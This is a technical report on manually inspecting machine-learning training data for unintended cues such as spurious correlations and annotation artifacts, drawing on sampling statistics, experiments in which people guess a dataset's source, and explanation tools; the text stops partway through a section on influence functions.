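# Manual inspection of training data as a safeguard against unintended learned cues

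## What unintended cues are and what inspecting data means

Machine-learning models learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so they can pick up regularities in the examples that nobody intended them to learn. Manual inspection of training data means that people read or look at the raw examples, usually before training, to find such regularities and other faults. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, includes an example of such a regularity from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. Student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map (a picture of which pixels matter most to a model's output) showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

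The bubbles were an *unintended cue*, a feature that predicts the target in the training data and that a model learns to use, though the developers did not mean it to. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule that relies on such a cue a shortcut. Others call this the Clever Hans effect, after an early twentieth-century German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture and expression.

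Four related terms have different meanings. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between a feature and a label that holds in the dataset but not in the task the dataset represents. For example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, but a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird. A *confound* is a variable linked to both the input and the label, which creates a spurious correlation. In Dietterich's case, it was the day of photography, which was correlated with both the insect and the bubbles. An *annotation artifact* is a regularity that people introduce when they write or label examples, such as the word "not" appearing more often in right answers than in wrong ones. *Contamination* is material in the training data that should not be there, especially test questions or near copies of them. A model trained on a test question may answer it from memory.

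Researchers do not use these words consistently. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious, which seems right. They also divide spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world before data collection, such as the one between ducks and water. Others come from the collection itself, as they would if every waterbird photograph carried a photographer's signature. Inspectors have more trouble with the first kind, because a dataset full of ducks on water accurately reflects the world.

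### Why models pick up such cues

Training usually minimises the average error on the training examples. For each input x with label y, the procedure compares the model's output f(x) with y and adjusts the model to shrink the gap. The error depends only on the output, not on how the model reaches it. Suppose the input contains a cue z. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, write the dangerous condition as P(y | z) ≈ P(y | x) on the training data, which means that the cue predicts the label about as well as the whole input does. A model that computes its answer from z alone then scores about as well as one that does the task.

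Steinmann and colleagues collect several explanations for why models so often use unintended cues. A cue may be simpler to learn than the intended features, or it may predict better in the training data because the intended features are noisier. Geirhos and colleagues add that the most common loss function for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

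They demonstrate the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learns to tell them apart and classifies new images with the same placement very well. On test images where location no longer predicts shape, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned location instead of shape.

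The usual test could not have exposed this. Developers normally split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other, so a cue that works in the training part also works in the test part. In the toy dataset, a rule based on shape, a rule based on location and a rule that counts white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) would all pass. Only data that differ systematically from the training set can distinguish these rules. The same problem arose in a competition to classify photographs of fish. One entrant's first model solved the task almost at once but failed on the organisers' validation set. The boat from which a photograph came had predicted the fish.

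There is disagreement about how much this matters at scale. Geirhos and colleagues hold that cues do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. Branwen thinks the danger is exaggerated because few shortcuts work across many classes and pictures from many sources, and training gradually removes them. Branwen cites a 2011 experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a car classifier trained on one image collection fell from 57% to 36% accuracy on the cars of another. The drop is large, but the remaining accuracy is still well above zero. A model can learn much of the task and still rely on cues, so decent performance on outside data does not show that a dataset is free of them.

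### Four tasks in "looking at the data"

The advice to look at the data conflates four tasks, and a person can succeed at one and fail at the next.

*Noticing a pattern* is the easiest to picture. The students who photographed Dietterich's insects presumably saw bubbles all day. *Recognising that the pattern is tied to the label* requires comparison, and someone who looked through the pictures from only one box would have had nothing to compare them with.

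*Judging that the link is illegitimate* is difficult because researchers do so on different grounds. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 65 research papers and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition of "spurious". Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not generalise to new data, would not be used by a human, or was socially harmful. These grounds can conflict, so two careful inspectors could disagree about whether to act on the same cue. For example, dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside a mole that worries them, so a ruler in the photograph predicts cancer. The ruler is irrelevant in that it is not part of the mole, but its presence reflects a doctor's suspicion. Branwen questions whether dermatologists will stop measuring worrisome moles. If they don't,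 the cue may keep working in the clinic.

*Foreseeing that a model will use the cue* depends on the model as well as the data. The network that learned the location of stars and moons was fully connected. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut, though an inspector would have seen the same pictures. Removing a known cue may not be enough either. Geirhos and colleagues recount that a hiring tool developed at Amazon favoured men even without applicants' names, since it could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. An inspector could remove every illegitimate pattern that turns up without predicting whether the model will use it, but that can mean discarding a lot of data, and it still requires the other three tasks.

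### Three kinds of cue

How much a person can learn by reading the data also depends on where the cue is visible. The three terms that follow are specific to this report.

A *single-example cue* is one that a person can see in a single example, such as a ruler beside a mole, a photographer's tag, or a hospital's marker on an X-ray. A reader who notices one still has to check whether it correlates with the label, but knows which feature to check.

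An *aggregate cue* looks ordinary in each example and shows only when someone counts or compares examples by label or source. A star in the top right corner or a "not" in a sentence isn't odd on its own, so a person can see many examples with such a cue, understand each one, and have no reason to question it.

An *imperceptible cue* is one that models can use but people cannot perceive, even when told to look for it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard datasets contain many highly predictive patterns that humans cannot make sense of. They took adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that lead a model to the wrong class, labelled each one with that wrong class, and trained new networks on them. The images looked mislabelled to people, but what the networks learned from them carried over to ordinary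 images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that networks can learn such features but adds that some adversarial examples instead exploit a blind spot in one particular model. A successful attack on a model therefore does not prove that its training data contains an imperceptible cue.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, reached a similar conclusion by removing pixels rather than altering them. They blanked out 95% of every image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the pixels a trained model relied on most. New models trained on these remnants lost very little test accuracy, though people could make out nothing meaningful in them. However, a trained model chose which pixels to keep, and that choice may itself carry information about the class. The remnants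 were also specific to the model, since the network that supplied them classified them with 94.8% accuracy and a second network of the same design with 25.8%. So even a perfect list of the patterns in a dataset would not tell an inspector which ones a given model will learn.

### How people and programs inspect data

Someone who inspects by hand has to decide which examples to read. A random sample gives every example the same chance of selection, so the reader can estimate how common a fault is. A sample from each class or source lets the reader compare groups, which is the natural way to look for an aggregate cue. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, recalled an instance decades later. A friend's early neural network could tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Leafing through the scores, Minsky saw that a bottom corner of the page held a single whole note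 in one set and usually four quarter notes in the other. A tool can also select the examples, such as outliers or the cases a model gets wrong. This finds rare faults faster but gives little information about how common they are.

Who inspects the data also matters. A layperson can spot a ruler in an image as well as anyone, but it takes a radiologist to judge whether a shadow on an X-ray is related to the disease.

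Actual practice is looser than any of these designs. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, interviewed ten people at Google who work with such data. All of them scanned examples in spreadsheets. One described the method as "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle", which is not a random sample. Seven also wrote their own analysis code. Model developers said they did not look at training data unless the model's outputs surprised them. Ten people at one company cannot represent a field, and the participants themselves stressed that these were their own habits, not best practice.

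*Automated auditing* uses statistics, trained models or language models to search a dataset, or a model trained on it, for problems. The main families are these:

- Correlation checks count how often each word, tag or metadata field goes with each label.
- Partial-input baselines are models trained on only part of each example, such as the answers without the question; if one still predicts the label, that part gives the answer away.
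- Ease-of-learning methods use a weak or briefly trained model to flag examples that it gets right suspiciously early.
- Subgroup and shifted-data tests compare a model's accuracy across groups or on data from a new source.
- Perturbation tests change or hide part of the input and record how the predictions move.
- Explanation methods map which parts of the input drive a prediction, and some cluster the maps so that a person can review a few groups.
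- Causal methods model how the data came about, in order to find hidden confounds.
- Overlap searches look for duplicates and for test questions in the training data.
- Language-model auditors read examples, or compare groups of them, and describe what they find in words.

Many of these methods need a trained model, so developers can use them before the real training run only if they first train a throwaway model. Pathak and colleagues note that correlation checks may miss complex relationships and that subgroup tests require someone to label the subgroups first. Manual and automated inspection also overlap, since several of the methods end with a person deciding whether a highlighted feature is legitimate.

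### The case for reading data, and the story of the tanks

Andrej Karpathy's blog post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) makes the best-known argument for reading training data. Its premise is that neural network training "fails silently". Ordinary software with a bug often stops with an error message, whereas a misconfigured network usually trains anyway and works a bit worse. Karpathy therefore spends hours looking through thousands of examples for imbalances, biases and spurious variation before touching any network code. Knowing the data also helps later, because a prediction that doesn't fit what the developer has seen is a sign that something is wrong. Phillip Isola's MIT lecture *Hacker's guide to DL* (2024) builds on this advice and puts data first in its list of topics.

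Reading through data, Karpathy found duplicate examples and corrupted images and labels. A reader can recognise a corrupted image from a single example and a duplicate from two. The post doesn't report that reading alone revealed any cue visible only across many examples, and it gives no way to tell how much he missed. The next step in his recipe is to write code that sorts and filters the data, and he says the outliers this finds "almost always" expose some bug.

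In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of dataset research, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) single out meticulous manual audits as a way to discover a dataset's most surprising and disturbing contents, which nobody would have written a query to find. One artist, for example, spent hundreds of hours watching an entire MIT video dataset. But Paullada and colleagues also concede that modern datasets are too large for anyone to scrutinise thoroughly, and suggest that statistical tools may show where to begin.

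Teachers often illustrate this with a story about an army that trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network passed its test on photographs held back from training but failed on new ones, because all the tank pictures had been taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy one. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, repeats the story with the words "legend has it". Branwen searched for a primary source and found none. The earliest printed version in Branwen's collection dates from 1992, and the versions disagree about whose tanks they were, which pictures were sunny, and whether the network relied on the sky, the shadows or how the film was developed.

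The story probably began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, about half a century earlier, he had suggested after a talk on tank recognition that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. No evidence has surfaced that he was right. The project that Branwen thinks Fredkin heard about seems to have processed its photographs in a way that removed overall brightness.

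Branwen would stop using the story even as a parable, partly because it implies that such failures are easy to see and that a person can diagnose them by comparing the photographs. Dietterich's insects are a better example because the pattern was visible in the pictures from the start, yet finding it took a saliency map of the trained classifier.

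## What a sample of examples can reveal in principle

Anyone who opened Dietterich's insect photographs could see the bubbles. A rarer cue may not appear in any of the examples a person inspects, but the chance that it will can be calculated with elementary probability.

### The chance of meeting a pattern

Suppose a fraction p of the rows in a dataset contains some pattern, and someone reads n rows chosen at random. Each row lacks the pattern with probability 1 − p, so all n rows lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the pattern at least once is therefore

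1 − (1 − p)^n.

The Tülu 3 dataset is a good test case because it is public. It contains about 940,000 prompts and answers that the Allen Institute for AI used to turn a language model into an assistant. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, counted several patterns in it while tracing odd behaviour in the trained model. Only 220 prompts, about 0.023% of the total, teach the model who made it. A reader would need about 12,800 random rows for a 95% chance of seeing one, and a reader of 300 rows has a 7% chance. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times. If each occurrence is in its own row, a reader of 300 rows has a 47% chance of seeing it, and slightly less if some rows repeat the word. The phrase "I hope it is correct" appears in more than 100,000 rows, so 27 rows are enough for a 95% chance.

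The same formula gives an upper bound on how common an unseen pattern is likely to be. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations with no complications, and said it holds for n above 30. Someone who has read 300 rows without finding a pattern can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than 1% of rows. In Tülu 3, 1% is 9,400 rows, more than forty times the number that taught the model its identity.

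These figures assume a random sample. The Google practitioner who read the first ten examples and some in the middle did not take a random sample. If a file stores its sources one after another, the first ten rows all come from the same source.

They also assume, optimistically, that the reader notices every instance. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 publications on visual search, including simulated baggage screening and the reading of medical images. People were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40% or more. If a reader overlooks 40% of instances, a pattern's frequency in effect falls from p to 0.6p, which raises the 12,800 rows to about 21,300. It is unclear how well these findings apply to reading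 training data. The effect was weaker when searchers were not told after each trial whether they were right, and dataset readers rarely get such feedback. But the searchers, unlike someone reading for unknown faults, knew what they were looking for.

### Seeing a pattern without seeing a correlation

Meeting a pattern is only the first step, since an unintended cue has to predict the label. Take a dataset of 10,000 examples with three equally common labels. One word appears in 100 of them. Sixty of those carry the same label, where about 33 would by chance, and the other 40 split evenly. A standard way to measure the discrepancy is the z-statistic, the gap between the observed and expected shares in units of the standard error:

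z = (0.60 − 0.33) / √(0.33 × 0.67 / 100) ≈ 5.7.

Values above 2 or 3 are already unusual for a single test, so a program that counts words would pick this one out easily.

A person who reads 200 random rows will see the word about twice on average. Roughly 40% of readers will see it once or not at all, and so have nothing to compare. If a reader sees it exactly twice, the two labels will match 44% of the time, against 33% for a word with no link to the label. One pair of examples isn't enough to tell these cases apart. With about 20 occurrences, even a lenient test (one-sided, at the 5% level) would have a three-in-four chance of detecting the link. Finding that many would take about 2,000 rows, a fifth of the dataset, and the reader would have to tally that word from the start.

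A reader can notice a stronger cue from far fewer examples. SNLI is a large dataset of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, report that "nobody" appears in 2,368 training examples labelled as contradictions and in only 13 with another label. Someone who read five examples containing the word would almost certainly see five contradictions, while the chance of that for a word unrelated to the label is 1 in 243. Reading a random sample can therefore expose a correlation when the cue is fairly common and almost always appears with the same label.

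### Competency problems and the build-up of small biases

Weaker cues are probably much more numerous, and there is a theoretical reason to expect them in any large dataset that people write or label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) make the strict assumption that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature, such as the presence of a particular word, should carry any information about the label. Formally, P(y | x_i) should be uniform over the labels y for every feature x_i. They call such a task a competency problem. Any correlation between one word and a label then counts as spurious, including the one between "amazing" and a favourable film review, because a competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone. It could follow a negation or be sarcastic. They accept that "amazing" does predict praise in real reviews, and that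 a developer who only wants accurate classifications should use it.

They then model how human bias spoils such a dataset. Imagine a task with two labels, 0 and 1, and a person who draws examples from a perfectly balanced supply. Whenever feature x_i appears with label 0, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws again. Label 1 keeps its full weight of 1/2 among the examples with the feature, while label 0 keeps only (1 − r)/2. The share with label 1 is therefore

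P(y = 1 | x_i) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r).

This is 0.5 with no bias and approaches 1 as r approaches 1. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles what annotators' habits produce, not that annotators work this way.

Collecting more data in the same way does not shrink the bias. It only removes the noise that hid it. If r = 0.1, the feature goes with label 1 in 52.6% of cases instead of 50%. The test statistic is

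z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share expected without bias and n the number of times the feature occurs. At 100 occurrences, z averages about 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance. At 10,000 occurrences it is about 5.3. The dataset has become more exploitable for a model that averages over all of it, while a person reading 200 rows is no better off than before. Hiring more annotators helps if their biases are unrelated and cancel out, but not if they share them, for instance because they all read the same instructions.

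Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 because it has three labels, and found many more deviations than earlier searches had suggested. Those searches used pointwise mutual information, which on balanced labels is equivalent to ranking words by how strongly they predict a label, with arbitrary cut-offs to exclude rare words. The z-statistic also gives more weight to frequent words. Its top two words for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and its top word for entailment was "there". Few readers would notice any of these words as cues, even after reading a thousand examples.

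To test whether models pick up on such words, they gave trained classifiers single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z against the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than the low-z words did, depending on the label. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2.2 points for the one label they report. This is decent evidence that models learn small statistical biases in their training data, although they acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently inside a real sentence.

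### Two replies

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that almost no realistic text would meet the assumption. The argument uses a toy language of restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". In this language, words can become correlated with sentiment in three ways:

- Reviewers may like pizza more than sushi, so "pizza" predicts praise.
- They may use negation more often in complaints than in praise, so "wasn't" predicts a complaint.
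- Even if they negate equally often in both, "delicious" predicts praise unless they negate exactly half of all their sentences.

For every word to be uninformative, reviewers would have to like both foods equally and write "wasn't" as often as "was", whatever their opinion. Real reviewers don't do that, so with enough data the test will flag nearly everything.

Eisenstein instead proposes a causal criterion, which is whether editing a feature of the text would change the correct label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" does not change whether a review is favourable, so a correlation between food and sentiment is a good candidate for removal. Replacing "was" with "wasn't" does change it, even in a dataset balanced so that "wasn't" does not predict the label. Word counts cannot distinguish these cases because they record only which words occur with which labels, not the effect of an edit. Eisenstein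 concludes that finding the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) goes further and argues that in language tasks the label does depend on most of the features researchers call spurious.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues want data that test linguistic competence, so a strict standard makes sense. Eisenstein's position seems more useful for someone checking training data as a safeguard, because a list of nearly every word doesn't help them decide what to fix. It also gives human readers a role, since they can often tell at once whether swapping a word should change the answer.

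Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any single word can mislead a model and extend the point to combinations of words. For example, a training set might contain "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and having learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding a second copy of each with the opposite label, which would leave a model nothing to learn. In general, a dataset balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest document has no signal left.

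They also doubt that removing all such correlations is desirable. When people are asked who the president of the United States is, they assume the question is about the current president, although it could be about the president in 2019 or in a television series. A model needs similar defaults, and it learns them from correlations that are sometimes misleading.

An experiment by Serrano and colleagues supports the point about combinations. They reweighted the examples in three datasets to spread thousands of individual words more evenly across the labels, then trained new models. The models' bias lessened somewhat but remained strong. One likely reason is that the reweighting strengthened the correlations between word pairs and labels. Reading a sample is even less likely to reveal these correlations, because a pair can't appear more often than its rarer word.

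### False alarms

A program can count every word, but it will also flag some words by chance. If it runs m independent tests at significance level α and no feature has a real link to the label, the expected number of false positives is m × α. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at the 5% level, which yield about three false positives. SNLI has a vocabulary of 28,000 words, so even at the 1% level an uncorrected search would produce about 280 false positives for each label.

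Gardner and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests to limit the chance of even one false positive. For 28,000 words at the 1% level, this raises the cut-off for z to about 5. The word in the worked example has a z of 5.7, so it is still flagged. But the correction makes rare words harder to flag. Even a word that always appears with the same label must occur at least 13 times. Extending the search to word pairs requires about 390 million tests and raises the cut-off to about 6.6, so the example word would no longer be flagged. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the expected share of false positives among everything flagged, which suits a search whose results a person will check anyway.

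People who inspect examples by hand also make multiple comparisons, without correcting for them. If a word is unrelated to a three-way label and appears in three of the sampled examples, all three will share a label one time in nine. In a sample with 90 such words, about ten will look like cues.

Even a real correlation may have little influence on the model. Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words most strongly correlated with each label and tested whether models were more accurate on examples where the label matched the word's usual one. They pooled all the words into a single test to avoid multiple comparisons. On SNLI and a dataset of duplicate questions, the evidence for this effect was very strong, with p-values of at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. On QNLI, which has the weakest word–label correlations of the three, the p-values for models trained from three random starting points were 0.0057,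 0.024 and 0.053, the last just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. They had also left out very common words, which tend to have high z-scores simply because they are frequent. These include "for" and "to", which were prominent in the earlier analysis, so the words an analyst flags depend on choices made beforehand.

A correlation can also be legitimate. Gardner and colleagues tested a grammar task in which a program decides whether a phrase belongs to the verb before it, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". The combination of "have" and "of" predicted the answer almost perfectly. They did not count this as an artifact, because "of" hardly ever attaches to "have" in ordinary English.

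### When to read by source or by search

Random reading is inefficient for finding patterns concentrated in one part of a dataset. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists the sizes of the 19 sources in the Tülu 3 dataset. About 85% of the occurrences of "elucidate" come from one coding source with 107,276 rows. All of the roughly 250 questions that credit an invention to the wrong person are in CoCoNot, a source of 10,983 rows used to teach the model when to push back. In NuminaMath, a mathematics source that makes up 6.8% of the data, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX typesetting code. The table gives the approximate number of rows a person must read to have a 95% chance of seeing each pattern at least once. The last column assumes the person reads the same number of rows from every source, and it counts only sightings in the pattern's main source.

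| Pattern | Random rows from the whole dataset | Rows from the right source | Equal numbers from all 19 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX in NuminaMath prompts | 190 | 12 | 230 |
| "elucidate" | 1,400 | 190 | 3,600 |
| False invention questions | 11,300 | 130 | 2,500 |

Knowing the right source always helps here, by a factor of between 7 and 87. When the right source is unknown, reading equally from every source is far better for the invention questions but worse for the other two patterns. Equal reading gives sources below the average size of about 49,000 rows more attention than a random sample would, and larger ones less. It therefore suits a dataset assembled from many pieces, where a tiny source can teach a distinct behaviour. The identity prompts appear to come from a source that Lambert and colleagues list as 240 hard-coded rows, made up of 24 prompts repeated ten times each. If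 so, a reader who opened every source would see an identity prompt immediately, instead of after thousands of random rows.

Reading by source also lets a reader compare sources, which matters more for finding cues than how often a cue appears in the sample. Only 0.07% of the prompts in Tülu 3's other mathematics sources contain LaTeX. Someone who read 20 prompts from NuminaMath and 20 from the others would expect about five with LaTeX in the first group and none in the second. A reader of 300 random rows would also see about five LaTeX prompts from NuminaMath, but unless each row showed its source, nothing would indicate that they came from the same one.

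Sorting by label helps less when the cue is a rare word. In the earlier example of 10,000 rows, a sample of 100 rows from each label would contain the word about 1.8 times under its favoured label and 0.6 times under each of the others, too few to show a difference. Searching for the word works much better. A reader can tally the labels on all 100 rows that contain it and get the exact 60–20–20 split, after reading a twentieth as many rows as a lenient test needed with random sampling. The reader can also judge whether the word ought to affect the answer. But the reader must first suspect the word, and with a vocabulary of 28,000 words, that will usually require a program that counts every word.

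## Experiments in which people look for a cue

Sampling theory gives the chance that a reader encounters a pattern, but experiments are needed to find out whether the reader recognises it as a cue. Only a few experiments have tested this. In some, people try to tell datasets apart, which requires finding a feature that differs between them. In others, people see the output of an explanation tool and judge whether a model is sound, or identify which planted word misled it. None directly measures how often someone who reads ordinary training data finds a cue that nobody suspected, which is what a developer would want to know.

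### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, invented a game called Name That Dataset. The player sees three images from each of twelve well-known collections and matches them to the collections. Most people in their labs got more than 75% right, compared with about 8% expected from random matching. Torralba and Efros then trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each collection, and it correctly identified the source of 39% of new images.

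People seem to have scored higher than the classifier, but the two tests were different. The classifier had to name the source dataset of single images drawn at random, while the people saw three images at a time, taken from those that were easiest for the classifier. The people also worked in object recognition and knew the datasets. The result is decent evidence that experts can recognise familiar datasets from their most distinctive images, but not that they can outperform a classifier.

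Letting a program choose the pictures helped people find cues. Torralba and Efros cropped pictures from five collections to show only the cars, and a classifier still identified the source collection 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. When they looked at the cars the classifier ranked as most distinctive, they saw that one collection tended to show cars from the side, another had many racing cars, and in a third, small objects often hid part of the car.

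Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, ran a fairer test with three much larger collections. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, CC contains captioned images from across the internet, and DataComp draws on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Twenty machine-learning researchers volunteered to name the source collection of 100 images each, seen one at a time. They had no time limit and could browse as many labelled examples as they liked. Their mean accuracy was 45.4% and their median 44%, and only two scored above 50%. Random guessing would give 33.3%. A neural network trained on a million images from each collection reached 84.7%.

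The 14 volunteers with experience in computer vision did no better on average than the other six. They did worse than the network, which did not surprise them. Nine of the 14 had estimated beforehand how well a network would do, and seven of those nine said 80% or more.

The participants also listed the clues they had used:

- For YFCC, six mentioned people, three mentioned scenery and two mentioned high resolution. Weddings and sport also came up.
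- For CC, two mentioned cartoons. Others named logos, furniture, animals and clean backgrounds.
- For DataComp, three mentioned white backgrounds, and two each mentioned products, text and animated pictures.

Several of these clues conflict. Volunteers cited cartoons, products and logos as clues for both CC and DataComp, and people as a clue for both YFCC and DataComp. Liu and He think that a white background helped but the presence of people did not, because all three collections contain many people. The volunteers apparently found a few weak aggregate cues and mixed them with false ones, as one would expect from people making many informal comparisons on a modest sample.

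Part of the gap between the network and the volunteers reflects how many images each had seen. When the network was trained on only 10,000 images per collection, without the usual random cropping and distortion, its accuracy was 43.2%, about the same as the volunteers', but adding cropping and distortion raised it to 72.4%. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate a difference in perception, but it is still a realistic comparison for an audit, because hardly anyone will study 30,000 labelled pictures to look for a difference they may not find.

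### A cue that depends on how the data is displayed

Liu and He tested whether the network was using traces of image processing, such as compression, instead of content. When they retrained it on images with altered colours, added noise, or blur, its accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They concluded that such traces were not the main explanation for its accuracy.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. The three collections store images at different sizes, and resizing them all to one size before training leaves faint distortions that depend on the original size. To test whether networks use these distortions, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Three trained networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures measured 640 × 640 pixels, a size typical of CC,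 the networks assigned about half of them to CC. New networks trained only on the difference between each image and its resized copy reached 88% to 89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the images themselves.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They described each image with DINOv2, a network trained to describe altered copies of a picture in the same way, and sorted the descriptions into three clusters without using the source labels. The clusters matched the collections 47% of the time, which is close to the volunteers' score, although they draw no conclusion from the similarity. The method probably understates the differences in content, because clustering groups images by whatever varies most, which may not be what separates the collections. A simple classifier trained on the same descriptions with the source labels reached 67%. Image size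 therefore seems to explain a large part of the network's advantage, but perhaps not all of it.

The same cue can be hidden or obvious depending on how the data is inspected. Saleknia and Sabokrou say that telling the collections apart becomes "almost trivial" when the images keep their relative sizes, though they did not test this on volunteers. Someone who views the images as the model receives them, all at one size, has little chance of noticing the distortions, but would see the difference straight away in a list of the original dimensions by source. An inspector should therefore look at the raw files and their metadata as well as the processed inputs.

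### The same game with text

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested whether people could tell apart texts from C4 and FineWeb, two collections of web text for training language models. Both collections come from Common Crawl and went through similar filtering. Two machine-learning researchers looked at several texts from each collection and then sorted 100 unlabelled texts, half from each. Their average accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A small language model reached 88%.

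With 200 judgements in all, the human score has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The gap is real for these two readers but may not hold for others. They had also seen only a few examples, whereas the model had trained on 160 million tokens (words or parts of words) from each collection, which is more than 100,000 texts.

Mansour and Heckel tested which features revealed the source by removing one kind at a time. When they deleted line breaks, list markers and other layout, the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 72%. When they had another language model rewrite every text, accuracy stayed at 80% or more, but it fell to 66% when they also told the rewriting model to avoid unnecessary formatting. Layout, vocabulary and subject matter all contributed, and none of them explained the result alone.

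A reader can see some of these differences once they know where to look. In a third collection, DCLM-Baseline, the extraction program very often put line breaks between sentences. The breaks are visible in a single text, but they look like ordinary web formatting until the reader compares it with text from elsewhere.

### Why recognising a source is not the same as finding a harmful cue

Mansour and Heckel call these traces "fingerprints". They dropped the word "bias" because readers might take it to mean social prejudice. The neutral word fits, since a trace of the source does not harm a classifier by itself. It becomes an unintended cue only if the source also predicts the label, as the day of photography did for Dietterich's insects. If every source supplied the labels in the same proportions, recognising the source would not help a model predict the label.

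Models often perform worse on data from a different source, as Torralba and Efros found with the car classifier mentioned in the first section. Mansour and Heckel found that a language model trained on C4 predicted FineWeb text less well than one trained on FineWeb. These results show that the collections differ in ways that affect models, but they don't show that the features that identified the source caused the worse performance.

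People who score poorly in the guessing game may still be good at spotting other cues. A ruler beside a mole, for example, is easy to see even if nobody can tell which hospital took the photograph. The game is most relevant to datasets assembled from several sources, where different labels dominate in each source. These experiments suggest that people who look at examples from such datasets will often miss cues that a model can use.

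### How explanation tools point to a cue

An inspector can also train a model first and then examine what it relies on. The experiments below use three kinds of tools, each of which shows a person something different.

*Saliency maps* score each part of one input. For an image, the program calculates how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the model's score for a class. It displays the sizes of these changes as a heat map, |∇ₓF(x)|, where ∇ₓF(x) is the gradient of the class score F with respect to the pixels x. Such maps tend to be noisy. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Another, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The user has to judge whether the bright regions belong to the object or to something irrelevant.

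*Influence functions* score training examples. They estimate how the model's error on a test example x_t would change if a training example x_i counted slightly more during training:

I(x_t, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

Here ℓ is the error on an example, and ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H is a matrix that describes how the total training error curves as the parameters change. The calculation has three steps:

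1. The gradient for the training example gives the direction in which that example pulls the parameters.
2. Multiplying it by −H⁻¹ turns the pull into the shift that the parameters would actually make.
3. Multiplying the result by the gradient for the test example gives the effect of that shift on the test error.

A negative score means that the training example helps the model with the test example. The program ranks all training examples by score, and the user reads the top ones and tries to work out what they share with the test example. The matrix H is very large for a large network, so in practice the scores are approximate and can be inaccurate.

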